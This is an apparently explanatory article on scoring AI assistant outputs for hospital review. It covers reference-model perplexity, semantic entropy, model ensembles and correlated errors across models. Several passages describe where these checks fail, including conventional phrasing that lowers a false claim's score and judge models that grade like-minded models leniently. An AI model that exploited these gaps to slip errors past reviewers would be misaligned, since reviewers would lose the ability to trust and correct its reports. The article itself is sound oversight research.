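Recording an expectation takes a reviewer about a minute, and some reviewers don't have one. A reference model can score any text in seconds, including a long program or a finding nobody asked for. The hospital's software gives the model the question followed by the assistant's output, then records the probability the model gives each piece of the output, based on everything before it.

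These pieces are tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. At every position in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software picks one of these tokens. To score a text that already exists, it looks up the probability of the token that is actually there. For an output of *n* tokens, the score is their average surprisal:

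$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(t_i \mid \text{question},\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Researchers usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of this score. A text with a perplexity of 8 has an average surprisal of 3 bits, the same as if there were eight equally likely tokens at each step.

Suppose the assistant concludes that "Patients taking the drug had fewer falls", and the reference model gives the tokens these probabilities:

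| Token | Patients | taking | the | drug | had | fewer | falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Surprisal (bits) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |

The average is 1.6 bits, a perplexity of 3.1. Suppose also that the model gave "more" a probability of 0.8 at the point where the assistant wrote "fewer". If the assistant had written "more", that token would have scored 0.3 bits instead of 2.3, and the average would have been 1.3 bits, only 0.3 lower. In a report of 300 tokens, reversing the finding in this way would change the average by less than 0.01 bits.

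### Separating the claim from its wording

Averaging surprisal over tokens keeps long outputs from scoring higher just for being long. But the average can stay low when a strange claim is surrounded by ordinary prose, and a rare name can raise the score of a routine claim. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) describes an abstract about how liquids turn into glass, which proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, gave the token "distort" a probability of about two in a million, or 19 bits of surprisal. The odd term may point to a new idea in this case, but a new brand name for an old drug could score just as high.

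A model also divides its probability among different ways of saying the same thing, so "Paris" and "PARIS" each take a share of the probability of the same answer. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, discusses this problem, which earlier researchers called surface form competition. Suppose the model gave "fewer" a probability of 0.08 and gave phrases with the same meaning, such as "less frequent", a combined 0.12. It would still favour a rise in falls by four to one, but "fewer" would score 3.6 bits and cross the hospital's 3-bit threshold for checking.

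One remedy is to score only the words that state the conclusion, with the rest of the output as context. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) similarly recommends adding up surprisal over meaningful units of code, such as statements, instead of averaging it over a whole snippet. A code editor could then highlight the improbable parts for a programmer.

What the score measures depends on the context given to the reference model. If the model is given only the question and the method, a high score means the finding is unexpected. If it is also given the assistant's table of results, which shows falls dropping from 80 to 40, the word "fewer" in the conclusion will be almost certain, and the score will measure only whether the conclusion matches the table. A hospital might want both scores, but should not treat one as a substitute for the other.

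Context can also mislead the model. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested ten language models on short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but doesn't eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The "again" makes no sense, because she hadn't eaten an apple before. But the models gave "apple" a lower surprisal than in a version that had mentioned only pears. Human readers experience the same illusion. If the assistant's introduction mentions a reduction in falls, even to say that earlier studies did not find one, the same conclusion may get a lower surprisal score at the end.

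Comparing the conclusion with its opposite removes much of the effect of length and rare names, since both versions contain them. In the example, the model makes "more falls" four times as likely as "fewer falls", a difference of 2 bits. If these are the only two options, "fewer falls" has a probability of one in five, or a surprisal of 2.3 bits. The reviewers' forms allow the same comparison if we leave out the answer that falls barely change. The geriatrician gave a drop 10 of the remaining 70 percentage points, which is 2.8 bits, and the analyst gave it 50 of 70, or 0.5 bits. The model's result is much closer to the geriatrician's expectation, but it covers only the direction of the effect. To score the claim that falls halved, the software would need the model's probabilities for all four rows of the form. Katz does something similar by measuring the surprisal of every point on a rating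 scale, which also shows how widely the model's probability is spread across them.

The hospital could also subtract the surprisal under a second, more general model, which amounts to taking a ratio of the two probabilities. A drug name with a surprisal of 12 bits under both models would then score zero, and high scores would go to text that is improbable specifically under the medical model. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used a related ratio to detect passages a model had memorised, comparing the model's perplexity with how far zlib, a general-purpose compression program, could shrink the text. Their work supports the idea of a baseline but not its use for finding errors.

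### Buggy code

Software engineers tested this kind of score long before AI wrote much of their code. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) studied 8,296 bug fixes from ten open-source Java projects. Their language model, far simpler than today's, predicted each token from a few neighbouring ones, using counts from the file itself and the project's other files. They treated the lines that a fix removed as buggy and compared the average surprisal of those lines with that of other lines.

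In fixes that removed at most two lines, the buggy lines scored about 1.7 bits per token higher than the rest. When Ray and colleagues included fixes of up to 30 lines, the gap fell to about 0.8 bits, possibly because large fixes also replace many harmless lines. Scores dropped after programmers fixed the bugs.

Three of their examples show when the method works and when it fails. In Lucene, a search library, one line created a directory without checking whether that succeeded. The line scored 9.2 bits because similar code usually included the check, and the corrected line scored 5.3. In another project, a programmer copied a statement about `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line scored low because the project already contained the same statement, and correcting it raised the score by 5.75 bits. A new but harmless logging statement scored high, which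 was a false alarm.

Ray and colleagues also ordered lines by score, as a programmer with time to inspect only some of the code might. Within the first 5% of lines, ordering by the raw score was only 17% better than a random order at finding bugs early. The score did more than twice as well as random once they compared each line with others of its type, such as loops or declarations, and gave more weight to types with a history of bugs. The adjusted score was about as useful as two established bug-finding programs, PMD and FindBugs. But there was only one buggy line for about every 660 unchanged ones. Even if a marked line were five times as likely as average to contain a bug, over 99% of the marks would be false alarms.

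*Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) applied the idea using large language models trained on code. It measured how much each proposed fix changed the program's surprisal to decide which fixes to test first. This saved one repair tool an average of 24 test runs per bug. False alarms do little harm here because other tools have already narrowed down the candidates and a test will show whether a fix works.

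*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) mentions a policy of reviewing AI-written code more lightly when the model that wrote it was highly confident. This assumes that predictable AI code has fewer defects, as predictable human code does.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, found that this assumption can fail. They took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and had three families of AI models write versions from the same descriptions. For each author, human or AI, they calculated the correlation between how unpredictable the code was and how many defects it had, adjusting for the amount of code. A positive correlation means that less predictable code had more defects.

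| Author of the code | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI models | Weakly positive | Weakly positive | Weakly positive |
| DeepSeek-Coder | −0.18 | −0.07 | Near zero or weakly positive |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −0.14 | Near zero | Near zero or weakly positive |

In Python, the most predictable code from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder tended to have more defects. Improta and colleagues attribute this to repeated templates. DeepSeek-Coder kept producing class structures that its programs didn't need, and Qwen2.5-Coder produced boilerplate with unused arguments. Mistakes become predictable when a model repeats them, so a team that reviewed the most predictable code lightly would miss these defects.

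The study has important limits. It counts warnings from automatic code checkers as defects, rather than failed tests, and some of these, such as an unused argument, may be harmless. It also scored each author's code with a simple model trained on that author's own code. The score therefore measures departures from the author's habits, and a reference model trained on human code might well give the templates a low likelihood. Newer assistants may also differ. When Improta and colleagues gave 600 difficult tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, its mix of defects resembled that of human code and showed no sign of the template problem.

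Even for human code, a correlation of 0.06 is too weak to guide the choice of which function to check. Ray and colleagues found a much clearer difference between lines, which is another reason to score small units. AI-written code may have fewer peaks in perplexity, since *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites earlier work that found perplexity more uniform in AI-written code than in human code.

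### Altered results in neuroscience

Luo and colleagues tested whether the score can be used to recognise a false research finding. They built BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts from the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, each paired with a version in which an expert had substantially changed the result but kept the text coherent. Each model had to pick the original, and the version with the lower perplexity counted as its choice. The test therefore measured how well the score works when a claim is compared with an alternative.

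The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The 171 neuroscientists who took the same test averaged 63.4%, and the 20% of answers with the highest self-rated expertise averaged 66.2%. The models were also right more often when the two perplexities were further apart, so a larger gap is a reason to trust the comparison more.

The models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences that differed, and worse when the surrounding sentences came from other studies in the same subfield. The models' advantage therefore came largely from how well a result fitted the background and methods of its own study, not just from how natural the altered sentence sounded. This is good evidence that comparing likelihoods can reflect the content of a claim.

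*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that were trained on scientific text written backwards and also did very well on BrainBench. A model can evidently learn which findings go with which methods without reading in the order humans do. Its score may still be useful, but a low perplexity does not mean that the model has followed the argument as a scientist would.

BrainBench is also easier than the hospital's task. Every pair contained exactly one altered abstract, whereas a reviewer has a single report that may or may not be wrong. The software can write an opposite version, but the more probable of the two need not be true. BrainBench's false results also came from people who deliberately changed a published finding. An AI assistant is itself a language model, so its mistakes may be the sort of text that another language model rates as probable. *Scientific capabilities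 and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) applies the same choice between original and altered abstracts to another field, but it doesn't test an assistant's own mistakes either.

### New scientific papers

Zhang and Evans calculated the perplexity of over two million research abstracts with five open models. They used only papers published after each model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised them. The models ranked the papers very similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.93 between any two models.

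To check that the score reflects what scientists find surprising, Zhang and Evans asked 11 scientists from different fields to name surprising and unsurprising papers. Under Llama-3-8B, the 33 surprising papers had an average perplexity of 13.2, and the 20 unsurprising papers averaged 9.6. The average for all papers was 9.2, so even the papers the scientists called unsurprising scored slightly above average.

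In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more likely to appear in both the most and the least prestigious journals. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of perplexity multiplied the odds of appearing in the top 5% of journals by at least 1.72, and in the bottom 5% by at least 1.65. In the arts and humanities, the same rise multiplied the odds of appearing in a top journal by at most 0.32, and in a bottom journal by at least 3.55. A perplexity threshold that works for medical reports could therefore mean something different for historical ones.

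Journal prestige is a poor measure of whether a paper is correct. Retraction is a somewhat better one. The 354 papers in the data that journals later retracted had an average perplexity of 12.0 under Llama-3-8B, while papers behind *Nature*'s list of ten people who helped shape science in 2024 averaged 12.3. A reviewer who saw only the score couldn't tell a celebrated paper from a retracted one. Both deserve a closer look, which is a reason to use the score to choose which outputs to check, but never to reject an output on the score alone.

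Some of the difference may come from style. Zhang and Evans tested this by replacing up to ten words with synonyms in each of 1,000 abstracts, and found that perplexity shifted by less than half a standard deviation. They consider this a small change, but if the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of half a standard deviation would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to above 69% of the others. An assistant's word choice could easily determine whether its report crosses a threshold.

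### Which model to trust

A weak reference model gives a low probability to anything it hasn't learned, including sound but advanced work. If it never learned that blood-pressure drugs can make older patients dizzy when they stand up, it would mark the assistant's correct explanation as strange. Specialist training can help. Luo and colleagues trained a general model further on neuroscience articles from 2002 to 2022, and its score on BrainBench improved. They also found that models did worse after being tuned for conversation. A hospital should therefore consider a model that has had extra medical training but has not been tuned for conversation, even if it would be a poor chatbot.

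A stronger model should raise fewer of these false alarms, but it may share the assistant's mistakes. If both learned from the same articles, and those articles exaggerate a drug's benefits, the assistant will repeat the exaggeration and the reference model will assign it a high probability. On BrainBench, the same items tended to be difficult for different models, with an average correlation of 0.75, compared with only 0.15 between models and human experts. The close agreement in Zhang and Evans's rankings therefore suggests that a second model would add little independent evidence, although it also makes the choice of model less important for the ranking.

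Suppose the reference model marks 10% of true reports and, if its mistakes are independent of the assistant's, 60% of false ones. A report it doesn't mark then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, which by Bayes' rule raises the geriatrician's probability that the report is true from 28% to 47%. If the two share mistakes and the reference model marks only 20% of false reports, the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, and her probability rises only to 30%. The hospital can estimate these rates only by trying the model on reports it has already checked.

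If a hospital wants the score to reflect human expectations, a model that predicts text better may not be a better stand-in for the reviewer. Psycholinguists have long used surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word, since readers tend to slow down at unexpected ones. Takmaz and colleagues report a 2023 finding by Oh and Schuler that larger models, trained on much more text, match human reading data less well than their smaller predecessors. One plausible explanation is that a large model is trained on far more text than any person has read, so it can predict names and facts that surprise human readers. Reading time is not the same as doubt about a claim, so this evidence is indirect.

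In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) criticise treating probabilities from different language models as interchangeable. They compared three small models with people's guesses about the missing last words of 3,085 sentences. The best correlation was 0.45, and the match was weaker for words that few people had guessed, perhaps partly because rare guesses provide little data. Even so, the models were least reliable as a guide to human expectations for improbable words, which are the ones that trigger human review.

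Two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, gave very similar final probabilities, with a correlation of 0.92, but computed them through different internal steps. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues see this as a serious problem for theories of how people read, because a good fit doesn't show which process caused it. This matters less to a reviewer, who can use any score that finds errors, even without a theory behind it. Still, evidence for one model doesn't automatically apply to another.

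A threshold set for one reference model doesn't carry over to another. Models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexity scores average over different units, and some models predict text better than others. The average paper in Zhang and Evans's data had a perplexity of 13.6 under OLMo-1B, a small open model, and 9.2 under Llama-3-8B. A threshold of 12 would therefore flag the average paper under OLMo-1B but not under Llama-3-8B. If the hospital changes its reference model, it should reset the threshold or check a fixed share of the highest-scoring reports instead.

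### Unusual wording, unusual claims and errors

A reviewer can use two quick tests to check whether a high score reflects unusual wording or an improbable claim. If she rewrites the conclusion in plain words and the score drops sharply, the wording was unusual. If she then reverses the finding and the score drops again, the model assigns a low probability to the claim itself. A whole report's score mainly reflects wording, because most of the report's tokens have nothing to do with the main finding. BrainBench suggests that comparing two versions, with the method as context, is a much better guide to the claim.

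Neither test shows whether the claim is wrong. The score is a good sign of error when the error breaks a familiar pattern, as with the missing check in Lucene, but it may be low when the error follows one, as with the copied variable name or DeepSeek-Coder's templates. A common medical myth could also get a low score because many people have written it down.

The model's probability also differs from a reviewer's prior. Katz points out that a model may favour "Paris" as the capital of France because it has learned the fact, or only because the word usually ends such sentences. Similarly, the 0.2 for "fewer" describes how medical text tends to continue. If researchers publish more often when a drug works, the model's probability will overstate how often drugs work. With 0.2 as the prior, the claim that the drug reduces falls would have a probability of 83% after the assistant's report, and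 a check with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise it to 95%. The geriatrician's form gave a drop of at least 10% a prior of 10%, which leads to 68% after the report, so reaching 95% would take a check with a likelihood ratio of 9.

The hospital can still use a high score to find reports that need attention, especially when no reviewer has recorded an expectation. A low score is a much weaker reason to skip a check. Generative models sometimes assign a high likelihood to data unlike anything in their training data, and an assistant can lower its score just by phrasing a false claim in a conventional way.

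## Disagreement among repeated answers and among different models

A reference model scores an output by its words, so a false claim in conventional prose can go unflagged. The hospital can compare meaning instead by asking the assistant the same question several more times and checking whether the answers agree. If nine out of ten answers report that the drug cuts falls by half, the claim is at least stable. If the answers differ widely, the content of the original report depended largely on chance.

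To test the finding, the assistant has to repeat the whole analysis from the raw records. If it only rewrites the conclusion from the same table of results, the ten answers will agree whatever the table contains.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out the best-known way to measure this kind of disagreement. The software asks a model the same question ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's choice of tokens. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about France's capital. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*:

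$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

(The paper uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

Suppose nine of the assistant's ten answers report that the drug halves falls and one reports no effect. Asked which patients benefit most, the assistant names those over 90 five times, those who live alone three times and those on several drugs twice. The two entropies are:

$$\text{groups of 9 and 1:}\quad 0.9\times 0.15 + 0.1\times 3.32 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

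$$\text{groups of 5, 3 and 2:}\quad 0.5\times 1 + 0.3\times 1.74 + 0.2\times 2.32 = 1.49 \text{ bits}$$

The second number in each product is the surprisal of an answer in that group, so semantic entropy is the average surprisal of the assistant's answers, given how often it gives each one. Every answer to a question gets the same semantic entropy, so the software should also look up which group the report on the screen belongs to. A report among the nine that agree has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, while the one report that differs has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, which crosses the hospital's 3-bit threshold even though the entropy is low.

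Without the grouping step, ten sentences that reported the same finding in different words would count as ten different answers and score 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten. But the grouping can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The software treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. For a question with a fixed form, the hospital could use the form's rows as the groups, so that "halves falls" and "cuts falls by 48%" would count as the same answer.

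The paper's main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave its tokens. The simpler version described above only counts the answers, and it performed similarly. Counting also works when the assistant's supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities.

### How well disagreement finds errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school mathematics. They measured success by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

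The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For instance, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right mutant protein and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. They warn that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception.

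Those models are now old, and later results vary more. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested newer but small open models and found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.88 on trivia but 0.65 to 0.77 on medical questions. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), whose models include OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reports one set of results that ranges from 0.45 on mathematical word problems to 0.75 on trivia. On all eight groups of questions in that set, counting the answers did better than using their probabilities.

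Two further tests are harder to interpret. *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.60 for semantic entropy, but it uses its own benchmark and argues for a rival method. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a low-compute measure of how many words the answers share did about as well as semantic entropy on two models small enough to run on a personal device. However, each model got at most 12 of 200 questions right, too few for a firm ranking.

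Together, these results support using disagreement to decide what to check first. They give less support for skipping checks when answers agree, especially in medicine. Most of the results also come from models much weaker than those a hospital could now buy.

### Several good answers, or a model that does not know

An assistant asked several times to name a type of drug that makes falls more likely might say sedatives, then antidepressants, then opioids. The entropy is high although every answer is right. Researchers call variation that comes from the question aleatoric uncertainty, and variation from a model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Semantic entropy adds the two together, so it will raise many false alarms on open questions.

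Several models can separate the two. If they all spread their answers in the same way, the question probably has several good answers. If each one keeps to its own answer and the answers conflict, at least some of the models don't know. For *K* models, where $p_k$ is the distribution of model *k*'s answers over the groups and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions, the measure is:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

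*H* is the entropy. The first term measures the variation in the pooled answers, and the second subtracts the variation within each model. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the model, which is the average number of bits you learn about the answer from hearing which model gave it. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces this decomposition to work by David MacKay in 1992. *CoE* (2026) arrives at the same quantity by measuring how far each model's distribution is from the pooled one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Itti and Baldi also used for Bayesian surprise.

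The table applies the formula to two models that each answer ten times, choosing between answers A and B.

| First model (A, B) | Second model (A, B) | Pooled entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled answers look identical in the first three rows, and only the split between models shows whether ignorance is a likely cause. In the last row, the score is zero whether A is right or wrong.

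An ensemble is a group of models whose answers are compared. Researchers traditionally train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the data don't settle the question. Training a large language model several times would cost too much. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead uses a few existing open models of similar size, and finds that differences in meaning among their answers help identify confident errors that comparing one model's repeated answers misses.

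With only one assistant, the formula always gives zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that all of the assistant's uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even when it comes from missing knowledge. The result also depends on which models are in the ensemble.

Researchers dispute whether epistemic uncertainty should be defined as disagreement. *Position* (2025) considers a case in which only two models remain plausible and each is certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest by the mutual-information formula, but close to its lowest by a rival definition that counts how many plausible models are left. A reviewer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because two conflicting answers to a factual question can't both be right, and the one under review may be wrong.

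A more practical worry is that all the models may lack the same information. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that an ensemble can reveal and a part that it can't. It also describes a model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, but an ensemble of them would agree completely while missing all the information in the context.

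### The same wrong answer every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied answers that are wrong in the same way every time. They call an error self-consistent if a model's default answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled at random, all mean the same thing. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Comparing repeated answers therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

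Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on four models, separately for each kind of error. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. A score below 0.5 means the measure tends to rank errors as safer than correct answers. This happens because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary. A reviewer who checked the highest-entropy answers first would reach these errors last.

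How common confident wrong answers are depends on the questions and the model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. They were collected by 53 people on a graduate course, who each gathered 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, at least 80% of the full-size model's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, every person who tested the full-size model got a confident wrong answer.

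Bayes' rule shows that the agreement was weak evidence. The full-size model's most common answer was right in 48% of all cases and in 52% of cases with high agreement, so the likelihood ratio of high agreement was about 1.2. If the same ratio applied at the hospital, it would raise the geriatrician's probability that the drug halves falls from 28% to 31%. For GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version, told to reason step by step, the figures were 58% and 72%, a ratio of 1.9, which would raise her probability to 42%, still far below 95%.

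Ding couldn't establish which releases of the models the students had used, so he repeated the comparison using known releases on 48 questions. The full-size model again gave the same answer more often than the mini version and was no more accurate. An exploratory check on three of Anthropic's Claude models also found overconfidence at the top of the range. One possible cause is training that rewards a single preferred answer, which can make a model repeat an answer more often without making it more accurate.

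Models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty even to questions they can otherwise answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia and general-knowledge questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then added harmless text, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and looked for questions that the model now got wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This was true for certainty measured by token probability and by semantic entropy. The models they tested had at most 27 billion parameters.

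This suggests varying the question instead of just repeating it. If a prompt contains a misleading phrase, ten runs of it will all share that phrase, whereas a version without it may produce the right answer and reveal a disagreement. The order of the options also matters. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement had come from an option's position in the list. A hospital could test for this effect by reordering the rows of its form.

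Changing the prompt won't help if the model has learned a falsehood. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 0.58. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, but the difference was too small to be useful. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that a model had given a probability of at least 95%. Over 68% of one class of errors persisted through ten repeats, and agreement among the repeats was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

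Many current assistants write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi tested the effect of this using two Qwen3 models that can work with reasoning on or off, so that nothing else about the model changes. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* of a model's answers are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random match is:

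$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If four of five wrong answers are the same, the match rate is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. Althoubi compared the two settings on five problem sets for each model, and reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, the rate rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reviewer will therefore have fewer errors to find with a reasoning assistant, but disagreement among its answers will be a weaker clue to the errors that remain.

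Confidence scores didn't recover the lost information. Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five problem sets, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. For one model, high probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

### Whether other models make the same mistakes

A second company's model could help the geriatrician catch a mistake that the assistant always repeats. How much it helps depends on how often it answers differently from the assistant on the questions the assistant gets wrong.

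In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Leaving out the questions that both got right prevents accurate models from looking alike merely because they are accurate.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
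|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm implies that two models from different companies agree on 60% of their shared errors if both have average accuracy, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

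Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that covers all the questions and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

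Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions. They would both pick the right option 64% of the time and the same wrong one 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of zero would mean their mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts.

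Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. They also found that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models that make mistakes like its own. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A hospital that uses one model to approve another's work should expect the same leniency.

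Suppose a second model confirms 80% of the assistant's true claims and is right 80% of the time overall. If its mistakes were independent of the assistant's and spread evenly over the three wrong rows of the hospital's form, it would confirm 7% of false claims. Its agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 12 and raise the geriatrician's probability that a claim is true from 28% to 82%. But suppose instead that it errs on half of the questions the assistant gets wrong, and when it does, picks the same wrong row 60% of the time, as on Helm. It would then confirm 30% of false claims, so the likelihood ratio would be 2.7 and her probability would rise to only 51%. Agreement is even weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

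Recent studies also found shared errors outside general knowledge tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. With errors this correlated, averaging three models' forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.

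Disagreement among the models could still warn a reviewer of errors, even though that study calls majority voting unhelpful. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4%, so some model had given the right answer in about nine out of ten of the majority's mistakes. A reviewer who checked every question with a dissenting vote would have caught these. However, with 15 models of mixed quality, at least one will often dissent from a correct answer too, and the hospital would have to measure how many false alarms this caused.

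Tan and colleagues also found much less overlap than the leaderboards suggest. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Their questions had free-text answers, so the models didn't share a list of tempting wrong options. Their criterion was also stricter, since a wrong answer that a model gave 14 times out of 15 wouldn't count. Even so, the result is a good reason to consult a second model when the assistant agrees with itself, ideally a larger one from another developer, though the second model's disagreement is more informative than its agreement.

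### Surprisal relative to a field of models

With many models, the software can score one answer by how rarely the others give it. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, did this for 105 language models, in a project that began with 44 of them in July 2026. He sent each model 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times, and asked for one word in reply. The score for an answer *a* is its surprisal under the answers of all the other models:

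$$s(a) = -\log_2\frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

count(*a*) is the number of times the other models gave answer *a*, *N* is the total number of answers they gave, and *V* is the number of different answers. Adding one to the count keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

Suppose 790 of the other models' 832 answers are "oak", and there are 15 different answers. Then "oak" scores 0.1 bits and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits, although both answers are correct. Models' average scores across all requests ranged from 1.0 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional, to 5.3 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4. Of the 25 models that allow users to turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning narrows the range of answers.

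The hospital could score the assistant's report in the same way. Suppose 20 other models each fill in the four-row form ten times from general knowledge, and in 6 of the 200 answers falls drop by more than 40%. The assistant's report then scores −log₂(7/204), or 4.9 bits. The geriatrician's own prior gave 5.6 bits, so in this case the other models' answers would be a reasonable substitute for her prior.

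How common an answer is among models may not match how common it is among people. Among trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers, but in an earlier survey only 31% of American students named it first. Among fruits, 14% of the students said "orange", compared with 3 of the models' 828 answers. An answer that people find ordinary can therefore be very surprising compared with what models usually say, and the reverse may also be true.

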